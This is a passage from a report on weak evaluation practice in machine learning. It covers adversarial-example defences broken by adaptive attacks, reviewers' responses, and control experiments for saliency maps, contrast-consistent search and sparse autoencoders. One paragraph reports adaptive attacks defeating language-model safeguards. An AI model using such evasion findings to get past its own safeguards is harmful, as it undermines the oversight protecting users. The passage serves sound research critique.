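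*Thermometer Encoding* (2018), by Buckman and colleagues, was one of the defences that failed. It converts each pixel's brightness into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues obtained the same 80% when they repeated the original attack, but their own attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

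In the original paper, adversarial examples made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker without access to the defended model did better than one with full access. Other teams described stronger attacks but did not run them. One wrote that an attack covering more of its defence's random choices would be "computationally impossible", and another dismissed attacks on its full system as too difficult and expensive. Athalye and colleagues later carried out both kinds of attack.

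### Thirteen more defences

Authors soon began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. To find out whether these tests were adequate, Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and designed a new attack for each.

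All 13 defences performed worse than their authors had reported, and most gave no protection at all. Three weakened adversarial training when combined with it. The refutations are well supported, since the original authors confirmed that the new attacks worked on 12 of the defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to cover a variety of ideas and skipped ones that seemed likely to fail in the same way, so the sample was not random. But they reported on every defence they had chosen, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards.

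The original adaptive attacks were often poorly matched to the defence. Some authors reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence, and others gave their attack the wrong goal. One defence used a separate detector for each class of image, and an attacker needed to fool only the detector for the class the model wrongly chose. Its authors tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong classes at once, which wasted much of the attack's budget. Tramèr and colleagues used a better goal and reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. A paper could therefore include an adaptive attack, as reviewers might demand, and still test its defence poorly.

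Re-tests of language model defences have had similar results. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero rates. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Qi and colleagues re-examined safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify, and found that the tests could easily make them look more durable than they were.

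### What NeurIPS reviewers asked for

Three of the 13 defences came from NeurIPS, and their public reviews show how far reviewers anticipated the problem.

*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) adapts a method that telecommunications engineers use to protect messages from noise. The engineers use codes that differ from one another in many places, so a few errors cannot turn one code into another. Verma and Swami gave each image class such a code and trained several small networks to predict different parts of it, so an attacker would have to change many parts of the prediction at once. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031, ten points above Madry and colleagues' model.

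No reviewer on NeurIPS's review page for the paper (2019) asked for an attack designed for this defence. Reviewer 1 asked the authors to confirm that the attacker could see the whole system, and suggested testing the defence on CIFAR-10. Reviewer 3 also wanted CIFAR-10 results and asked for a stronger attack from a public leaderboard. Reviewer 2 was more sceptical, but about the theory, and argued that one of the codes merely repeated the same information and that the network's larger final layer would seem to cancel out its benefit.

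The authors' rebuttal included the CIFAR-10 results and a test against an attack from near the top of the leaderboard. The model kept 55% accuracy, compared with 44% for Madry and colleagues' model. Reviewer 3 called this "a big improvement" and raised their score, and Reviewer 1 raised theirs to 8. In the meta-review, the NeurIPS area chair praised "very promising results especially in the rebuttal".

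The leaderboard attack was stronger than the original one, but it was not designed for this defence. When Tramèr and colleagues read the code, they found that its last few calculations were numerically unstable and suspected that this was spoiling the gradient. They constructed their attack using a version of the defence without the unstable steps, and accuracy fell below 20%. Standard refinements to the attack brought it below 5%. The lack of an adaptive attack was a flaw that the reviewers had not flagged, and the experiment that persuaded two of them did not include one.

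*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a detector that looks for two properties of natural images. Small random changes to a natural image rarely alter the model's answer, but a gradient attack can alter it in a few steps. The detector rejects any image that lacks either property. In the abstract, Yu and colleagues claimed "unprecedented accuracy" even when the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked, and they ran their own adaptive attack to support this.

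In the NeurIPS reviews of this paper (2019), two of the three reviewers doubted that the tests were sufficient. Reviewer 1 wrote that the paper needed more to be convincing, including "attacks targeted to fool the detector", and named an existing attack that would be easy to adapt. Reviewer 2 asked what would stop an attacker from repeatedly generating images until one passed the detector. Reviewer 3 questioned the principle behind the detector.

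None of the three reviewers commented after the rebuttal, so the page doesn't show whether the authors' answers satisfied them. The NeurIPS area chair called it "a good paper addressing an important problem" and suggested discussing one more earlier method. The meta-review doesn't mention the requests for attacks on the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues' successful attack resembled the one Reviewer 2 had described. It adjusted an image repeatedly, using the results of the detector's two tests to choose each adjustment, until the image passed both. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, accuracy fell below 1%.

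The third defence compresses and reconstructs an image to remove an attacker's changes to a small number of pixels. In the NIPS reviews of *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Reviewer 1 asked whether someone could attack the algorithm itself. The paper did not include an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker typically needed to change 14.8 pixels to fool the defended model, compared with 15 for the undefended model.

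In two of the three cases, a reviewer correctly identified a serious flaw and the conference accepted the paper anyway. These cases don't show that reviewers can tell good defences from bad ones, because all 13 defences failed and a reviewer who doubted every one would have been right each time.

### Warning signs in the papers

It may be unfair to expect more of reviewers. They have a few weeks to read several papers, and designing an attack is research in its own right. Tramèr and colleagues studied each defence's code, tried several approaches and sometimes failed before they succeeded. Some of the work also required far more computing power than a reviewer would have. Training one version of a defence called ME-Net would have taken about ten years on a single processor, and the team decided not to test that version.

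However, reviewers could question a defence without breaking it. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one successful method, while a defender has to show that none exists. The burden of proof is therefore on the authors, and a reviewer can ask them to explain a suspicious result or run a further test. Verma and Swami ran a new attack during the rebuttal period at a reviewer's request, so at least some further tests are practical.

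Tramèr and colleagues described what made them suspicious of each defence before they attacked it. The table below lists the warning signs a reader could have found in the papers and the results of the re-tests. Percentages are accuracy under attack unless otherwise noted.

| Defence | Sign in the original paper | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Deliberately disrupts gradients, but authors did not try attacks that query the model directly | Fell from 50% to 0.16% with adversarial training |
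| The Odds are Odd | No clear sign, though the authors reported few results | Detection rate fell from 71% to 0% |
| Generative classifiers | Attacks with very large budgets did not reduce accuracy to zero | Attack on CIFAR-10 always succeeded |
| Sparse Fourier transform | No adaptive attack, and implausibly high accuracy | No better than an undefended model |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | No adaptive attack | Fell from 24% to under 0.5% |
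| Error-correcting codes | Accuracy near 40% with a budget large enough to erase the image | Fell from 57% to under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Attacks ran for only ten steps, and the model beat a leading adversarially trained one | Fell from 48% to 0% |
| EMPIR | No explicit adaptive attack | Fell to 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency (speech recognition) | Attack with an unlimited budget sometimes failed | Attack always succeeded, with slightly more distortion than without the defence |
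| Mixup inference | Adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the defence | Fell from about 57% to 44%, close to the 42.5% without the defence |
| ME-Net | Adaptive attacks did worse than a standard one | Fell from 50% to 32% with adversarial training |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | No obvious sign, but the attack's goal was slightly wrong | Two versions fell from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37% |
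| A New Defense Against Adversarial Images | Two attacks that usually perform alike had success rates of 8.5% and 32% | Fell to 0%, with no attacks detected |

Eleven of the 13 papers contained a visible sign that the attacks were weak. Some signs took specialist knowledge to spot, such as knowing that two attacks with suspiciously different success rates normally give similar results. A reviewer could spot others just by checking the paper against the list that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018. One sign on that list is that attacks with huge or unlimited budgets do not always succeed, as happened in the papers on generative classifiers, error-correcting codes and speech recognition.

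The error-correcting codes paper is the clearest case, because Verma and Swami nearly made the argument against their own result. They plotted accuracy on handwritten digits as the perturbation budget grew, and noted that a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every pixel the same shade of grey. All the digits would then look identical, so the model would give them all the same label and be right only about a tenth of the time. Yet their plot showed an accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget, which means their attack had missed an adversarial example they had just described.

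Because accuracy eventually fell to near zero, Verma and Swami called the plot "crucial evidence" that the defence did not rely on gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues considered it a tell-tale sign that the defence did. The plot is in the published version, and the reviewers may have read an earlier one. Two of them commented on larger budgets, but neither called the results suspicious. Reviewer 1 asked whether longer codes would help against a larger budget. Reviewer 3 counted the results at budgets of 0.4 and 0.45 in the paper's favour, because the model did much better there than Madry and colleagues' model.

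These signs are easier to spot in hindsight, and Tramèr and colleagues, who include some of the field's most experienced attackers, were looking for reasons why each defence might fail. Someone would have to read defences that held up in a similar way to learn how often the same signs are false alarms. Even so, reviewers' lack of time to run attacks does not fully explain why they missed the flaws, because many of the clues were in the reported results.

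Lack of time is a better excuse for reviewers when the paper itself showed few signs of a problem. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the asymmetrical adversarial training defence to withstand their attacks, because its authors "seemed to have done everything right". In other cases the problem was in the code, as with a 2024 defence that appeared robust because of a bug. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* showed an odd difference between two attacks but not the cause, which was that its version of projected gradient descent left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. The detector used the same version to count how many steps an image needed, so the omission probably weakened both the defence and its test.

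### How reviewers received the refutations

Tramèr and colleagues submitted a paper made up of refutations to NeurIPS in 2020. All three reviewers accepted that the attacks worked, according to NeurIPS's review page (2020). Reviewer 2 called the result "sobering" and wrote after the rebuttal that the paper mattered because it exposed "the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". The same reviewer wanted a more precise account of what each attacker could see and do.

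Reviewer 3 was less sure that the paper contributed enough, and called the technical part "not novel" because earlier work had already shown that many defences fail against stronger attacks and Tramèr and colleagues had broken these 13 with existing techniques. Tramèr and colleagues saw the use of existing techniques as part of their finding. They reasoned that if known methods could break the defences, the original authors could have used them too, so the problem was how researchers tested defences rather than a lack of tools.

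Reviewers can criticise any refutation for lacking novelty, because it tests someone else's idea and doesn't need a new method. This puts refutations at a disadvantage at conferences like ICLR, where Kargaran and colleagues found that complaints about novelty were the ones most closely associated with low ratings. The original defences had the advantage of novelty. Reviewer 3 of the error-correcting codes paper, for example, called its use of codes for robustness "very novel".

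Reviewers 1 and 3 also asked whether an automated tool called AutoAttack could have done the same job, a reasonable challenge to the paper's argument that researchers must design adaptive attacks by hand. In the published version, Tramèr and colleagues answered that AutoAttack had covered four of the same defences and only partially broken two that their own attacks had broken completely. It also could not be applied directly to many of the other defences, including those that detect adversarial examples. Both reviewers wrote that the rebuttal had addressed most or all of their concerns on this point.

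The NeurIPS area chair called the initial reviews mixed and recommended acceptance after several rounds of discussion, noting that the reviewers now saw value in the paper "although being not perfect". Reviewer 3 had suggested dropping some of the defences and focusing the main text on a few whose attacks involved a new idea. That would have made the paper easier to read, but the full set of 13 was its main evidence that weak testing was widespread. Readers could trust that evidence only because Tramèr and colleagues had included the less interesting failures.

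## Interpretability claims without control experiments

An attacker can refute a defence by breaking it, but explanations of a model's behaviour are harder to refute because nobody knows the right explanation beforehand. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, have often judged explanations by whether they look sensible. Looking sensible is a poor guide if the same method gives equally sensible explanations of a model that has learned nothing.

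A control experiment applies the interpretability method to a case where the claimed effect should be absent, such as a network with random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the explanations look the same as those for the trained network, they are not evidence of what it learned. Comparing a new method with an older baseline can't replace a control, because the new method may do better even if both would fail the control.

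Saliency maps, contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders all attracted wide interest before anyone had thoroughly tested them with control experiments. Later controls weakened the claims for all three but did not show that any of them is useless.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. If a network labels a photograph as a junco, a small bird, the map might highlight the bird and leave the background dark. The simplest kind shows the gradient for each pixel, or how much the score for "junco" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers have devised many variants, often because the pictures looked cleaner.

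*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two controls for these methods. The random-weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layers, and redraws the map at each stage. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. By the last step the network could no longer classify images, so a map that depended on what it had learned should have changed.

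In the random-label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 7 might be labelled "2", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They gave the medical example of explaining a CT scan. If the explanation stays the same after someone randomly reassigns all the diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

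| Method | How it makes the map | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by Grad-CAM | Discards negative gradients on the way back through the network | Almost no change | Guided backpropagation changed visibly but still marked most of the digit |
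| Gradient × input, and integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by the image itself | Outline of the object remained, but positive and negative values no longer matched | Shape of the digit remained, but positive and negative values changed |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The results for the methods in the last row depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The original and randomised maps ranked the pixels similarly if the researchers ignored the sign of each value, but if they kept the sign, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

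The multiplication explains much of this. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero. The digit therefore shows up in the map even if the gradients are noise, and someone looking at the map might conclude that the network relied on the digit.

An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image, can give the same false impression. It uses no model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

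### Reviewers' objections to the saliency tests

All three reviewers accepted the paper's basic idea, according to its NIPS reviews (2018). Reviewer 1 gave the paper a 7, but "wouldn't argue too strongly against rejection" because of flaws in the experiments and presentation. Reviewer 2 placed it just below the bar for acceptance, mainly because it relied on visual comparisons that the authors could easily have replaced with measurements, and because it barely discussed the results.

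Several objections concerned whether the tests measured what the authors thought they measured. Reviewer 3 doubted the random-label test. A network that has memorised the wrong label for a particular 7 still has to recognise that 7, and may use the same strokes to do so as a network that classifies digits correctly. Similar maps could then be correct for both networks.

Reviewers also questioned the paper's comparison of saliency maps with edge detectors. To explain why their outputs look alike, the paper analysed a network with a single convolutional layer and found that its saliency maps showed mostly edges. Reviewer 3 replied that such a network is little more than an edge detector, so a map of edges might be an accurate explanation of it. Reviewer 2 thought it unsurprising that the maps resembled edges, since neural networks process edges, and suggested measuring the correlation.

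Reviewer 1 pointed out that a network's architecture affects what it responds to even when its weights are random, and asked the authors to describe some maps as independent of the model's "parameters", not its "properties". The reviewer also asked whether the results depended on how the authors had chosen the random weights. A later revision reports identical results with two distributions of random numbers.

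Reviewer 1 also suspected a bug because the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. The Guided Grad-CAM maps should have been blank wherever Grad-CAM gave a value of zero, but they were not. If the code was wrong, Guided Grad-CAM's failure might have been the authors' mistake rather than a weakness of the method. The review page doesn't include the authors' reply, and Reviewer 1 did not comment again.

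Reviewer 3's main concern was that all the methods tested were variants of the gradient. After the authors added more methods and some ImageNet results in the rebuttal, the reviewer raised the score to 8 but still wanted a thorough discussion of the random-label test.

Later work supported some of these doubts. In most photographs of a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object because nothing else is there. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. The researchers trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which part of the image each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps differed from those of a random network. The researchers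 saw no reason on this evidence to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

The random-weight test has nevertheless remained useful as a first check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that backpropagated gradients without modifying them responded to random weights, which fits the original contrast between gradients and guided backpropagation. Papers that propose new methods now include the test, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does. Passing it shows only that a map depends on the weights, and as Reviewer 1 wrote in 2018, the test can identify bad explanations but not really good ones.

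### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022; published at ICLR 2023) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that tries to detect whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, regardless of its output. The output can differ from the internal representation because a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. Training it on human ratings doesn't solve this problem if people can't tell which answers are correct. CCS therefore looks for this representation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without using labelled answers.

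The method starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both texts. They subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone does not distinguish the pair.

Next, they train a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1. This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, the training procedure minimises the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

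loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises inconsistency. It is zero when the probabilities that "yes" and "no" are right add up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises low confidence. It is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0 + 0.01 = 0.01.

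Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. They tested CCS with six models and ten datasets, and left one model out of the average because its training had included most of the datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when they asked the models directly and corrected for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labelled answers scored 83.7%.

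"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports a test that tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions followed by wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy on direct questions fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, the paper's probe, rose slightly for that model, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that the probe was not just copying what the model would have said, though it doesn't establish what else the probe was tracking.

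CCS sorts questions into two groups, but its loss does not determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labelings on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

### Why any yes-or-no feature fits

The loss has no term for truth, and many other features satisfy it equally well. Suppose a probe detects only a feature h, which is 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. The probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text.

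For "Are cats mammals?", h is 1, so p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0:

loss = [1 − (1 − 0)]² + [min(1, 0)]² = 0

For "Is Paris in France?", h is 0, so p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1:

loss = [0 − (1 − 1)]² + [min(0, 1)]² = 0

This probe answers "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to all the others, including the one about Paris, and its loss is zero, the best possible score under the method. Any other feature that divides the questions into two groups would also give a loss of zero. A probe that detected truth would have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer it.

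Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) published this proof and a more general one in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The more general proof turns any probe into a probe for an arbitrary feature by replacing each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where that feature disagrees with the original probe's feature. The loss stays exactly the same, provided the original formula is first corrected for a slight bias towards low probabilities.

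The proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. An actual CCS probe is linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activations. To act as the animal detector above, it has to give a high value to animal questions ending in "Yes" and to other questions ending in "No". It can do this only if the model's activations represent that combination linearly, which has to be tested by experiment.

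### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts. In one experiment, they asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting point, CCS identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

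Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that real datasets don't contain anything so artificial, so they tried a more plausible distraction. They inserted the opinion, also assigned at random, of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copied. CCS learned to predict whether Alice thought a review was positive and largely ignored the review itself. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

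In another version, Alice didn't state an opinion about the item in question. The model had to classify short texts by topic, and earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice always giving the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies, while the probes remained fairly accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods of grouping the activations were less affected.

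These results don't prove that the probes found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. In the version with explicit opinions, a probe could have got the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matched the one Alice used. But both explanations count against CCS, because neither feature is the model's own knowledge of the review.

On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, CCS and the simpler methods also did better with Chinchilla when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues argued that the instruction shouldn't matter if the methods detected knowledge. This argument is weaker than the others, because such an instruction might make a model represent the truth more clearly, and the effect was less systematic in other models.

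Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of data varies most, without using any measure of truth or consistency. Burns and colleagues had applied it to the differences between the paired activations and presented its success as a sign that truth is prominent inside models. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that, by their own figures, PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's performance therefore seems to come from pairing the texts, and very little from its special loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that PCA and CCS agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would explain.

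### The defence of contrast-consistent search

Burns defended the broader approach in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* (2022), arguing that methods that rely on human labels may stop working once models know things that people don't, while a method without labels might still work. Burns accepted that a model could contain other truth-like features, but expected few enough that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs.

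Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. Stricter consistency conditions might exclude "Banana" and "Shed" but probably not the opinions of someone who is coherent but mistaken. They conceded that using labels is also difficult, since people would have to supply accurate ones even for questions beyond human knowledge.

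*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix CCS. It pointed out that CCS removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the "Yes" or "No" ending, and then assumes without evidence that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

The paired texts themselves have proved useful. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the correct answer. The most successful kind was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which needs labelled answers. This is fairly good evidence that a probe can find a correct answer that a model represents internally but doesn't output, but not that the consistency loss can do so without labels.

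### Sparse autoencoders

CCS looks for a single feature, whereas sparse autoencoders try to find all the features in part of a model at once. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated subjects. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may happen because models represent more features than they have neurons. A model could do this by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons, called a direction, so that each neuron contributes to many features.

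A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder converts the model's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder has a direction, d₁, d₂ and so on, for each number in the list, and uses them to rebuild the activations:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises the following loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

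The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second pushes most of the numbers towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Each position in the list, called a latent, is a candidate feature. If a latent is active only when the text mentions deadlines, for example, researchers might label it "deadlines".

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers use language models instead. One model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. Another uses only that explanation to identify which passages activate the latent (detection) or which words within them do (fuzzing). A high score shows that the explanation predicts when the latent is active. It doesn't show that the model being studied learned the feature in training or uses it for anything, so it is unclear whether the score has construct validity,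 meaning that it measures what its users take it to measure.

### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weight test to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, published at ICLR in 2026. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so a repeated word got different input each time.

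Fuzzing scores were close to chance with the noise, as expected, but in many settings trained and random models scored similarly. The difference was clearest for the smallest models and narrowed as size increased. That may explain why an earlier control had been reassuring. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared trained and random models and found that the two scored differently, but their models had only one layer.

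An untrained network with random weights can contain interpretable features, probably because text has a good deal of structure before any network processes it. Such a network represents the word "Tuesday" as a meaningless pattern, but the pattern is similar each time. An autoencoder can assign a latent to that pattern, and a language model will correctly explain that the latent responds to "Tuesday". The explanation scores highly even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week.

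Heap and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens (words or parts of words). In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, it stayed low, and many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The standard scores did not capture this difference.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

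*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model as it was and instead randomised parts of the autoencoder.

The first experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known features. About 20 were active at a time, and some were far more common than others, as in real models. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers might take for success. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

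They then trained autoencoders on real language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with three restricted versions. The frozen decoder kept its random initial directions throughout training. The frozen encoder kept its random initial weights, which largely fixed which texts activated each latent. The soft-frozen decoder's directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points.

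| Measure | Fully trained | Main baseline result | Versions with a fully frozen part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 (decoder), 0.60 (encoder) |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 (encoder) |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 (decoder) and 0.65 (encoder), in a setting where full training scored 0.70 |
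| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 (decoder), 0.63 (encoder) |

In the causal editing test, researchers alter a model's latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and check that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

The close matches in the third column are less damaging than they look, because they come mainly from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can learn a good deal about the model while staying near their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That leaves room for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful feature to which it was initially unrelated. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have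 a similarity of only about 0.02.

The fully frozen versions are better controls, and most of the measures distinguish them from trained autoencoders. The frozen versions reconstruct much less of the variation and do worse at causal editing. Only the test of identifying a concept from one latent fails to separate the two clearly, because some of the more than 70,000 latents will match almost any concept by chance.

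### How the scoring method changes the scores

The scores are also sensitive to how researchers calculate them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, presented at ICML, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied parts of the scoring procedure that papers often treat as details, including the collection of texts and the language model that writes the explanations. Together, these choices affected all four tested metrics more than the type of autoencoder did.

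In one set of results in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a metric ranged from −0.13 to 0.46 over five random draws, while scores for three types of autoencoder ranged only from 0.51 to 0.68. If two papers report different autoencoder scores, the difference may therefore come from the scoring. Averages can also look stable while the scores of individual features change, so the features that rank highest in one run may not in the next.

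Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable metric and fuzzing unreliable in every condition. This complicates Heap and colleagues' finding, because their main results used fuzzing. An unreliable metric could fail to separate trained from random models even if the autoencoders had found very different features. However, Heap and colleagues obtained similar results with detection, and Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability score also came from a detection test, so the problem is not limited to fuzzing.

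### The case for sparse autoencoders

These results do not show that sparse autoencoders fail to find real features. Heap and colleagues explicitly rejected that conclusion, and Korznikov and colleagues described their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". An average score can be uninformative even when many individual features are real.

Supporters can also point to a study of chess models, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts are already sparse, meaning that most words and ideas appear in only a few texts. A chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't necessarily correspond to a simple pattern in the input.

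The main practical argument for autoencoders is that they can suggest features nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe trained on labels finds only the concept the researcher chose in advance. If an autoencoder is used only to generate hypotheses, random controls matter less, because researchers can test each promising latent separately, for example by changing it and observing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. But claiming that an autoencoder suggests useful hypotheses is more modest than claiming that it has recovered the features a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues also cite several studies in which autoencoders performed poorly in practical applications.

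### Whether reviewers asked for controls

Before 2018, reviewers of papers on saliency methods had no standard test to ask for and would have had to devise one themselves. Reviewer 1 of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) knew of no earlier work that had evaluated explanations by randomising a model's weights or training labels. Reviewer 3 noted that researchers had often randomised both, but for other purposes.

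That excuse is weaker for the other two methods, because the random-weight test had been public for four years when Burns and colleagues released their paper, and for longer when ICLR published Huben and colleagues' paper. ICLR makes the reviews of both papers public, but these reviews and those of Heap and colleagues' paper were not checked for this report, so it is unclear whether any reviewer asked for a random network or a distracting feature. ICLR's acceptance of the papers doesn't show that no reviewer did, because NeurIPS accepted defences against adversarial examples after reviewers had correctly identified their main weakness.

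Existing counts of complaints don't show how often reviewers ask for control experiments either. Kargaran and colleagues' list has no label for missing control experiments, so a request for a random-weight test would probably have counted as a complaint about baselines or metrics. A study of interpretability reviews would need a separate category for such requests.

Reviewers could reasonably ask for these controls, since many take less work than designing an adaptive attack. Farquhar and colleagues' distractions required only changes to the prompts. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on a single processor, so a team with working code could add a random baseline during a rebuttal period. Some papers now include a random baseline from the start. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML paper on whether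 repeated training runs find the same features, compares every stability score with the result for a random set of directions.

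## Benchmarks and scoring methods that may not measure what they claim

Researchers can use random baselines to test whether an interpretability score depends on what a model has learned. Even if it does, the score may measure something other than what its name suggests, which is a common problem with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers, usually named after the ability or virtue researchers want to test, such as reasoning or honesty. Its construct validity is the degree to which the score measures that property.

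### An honesty test that rewards knowledge

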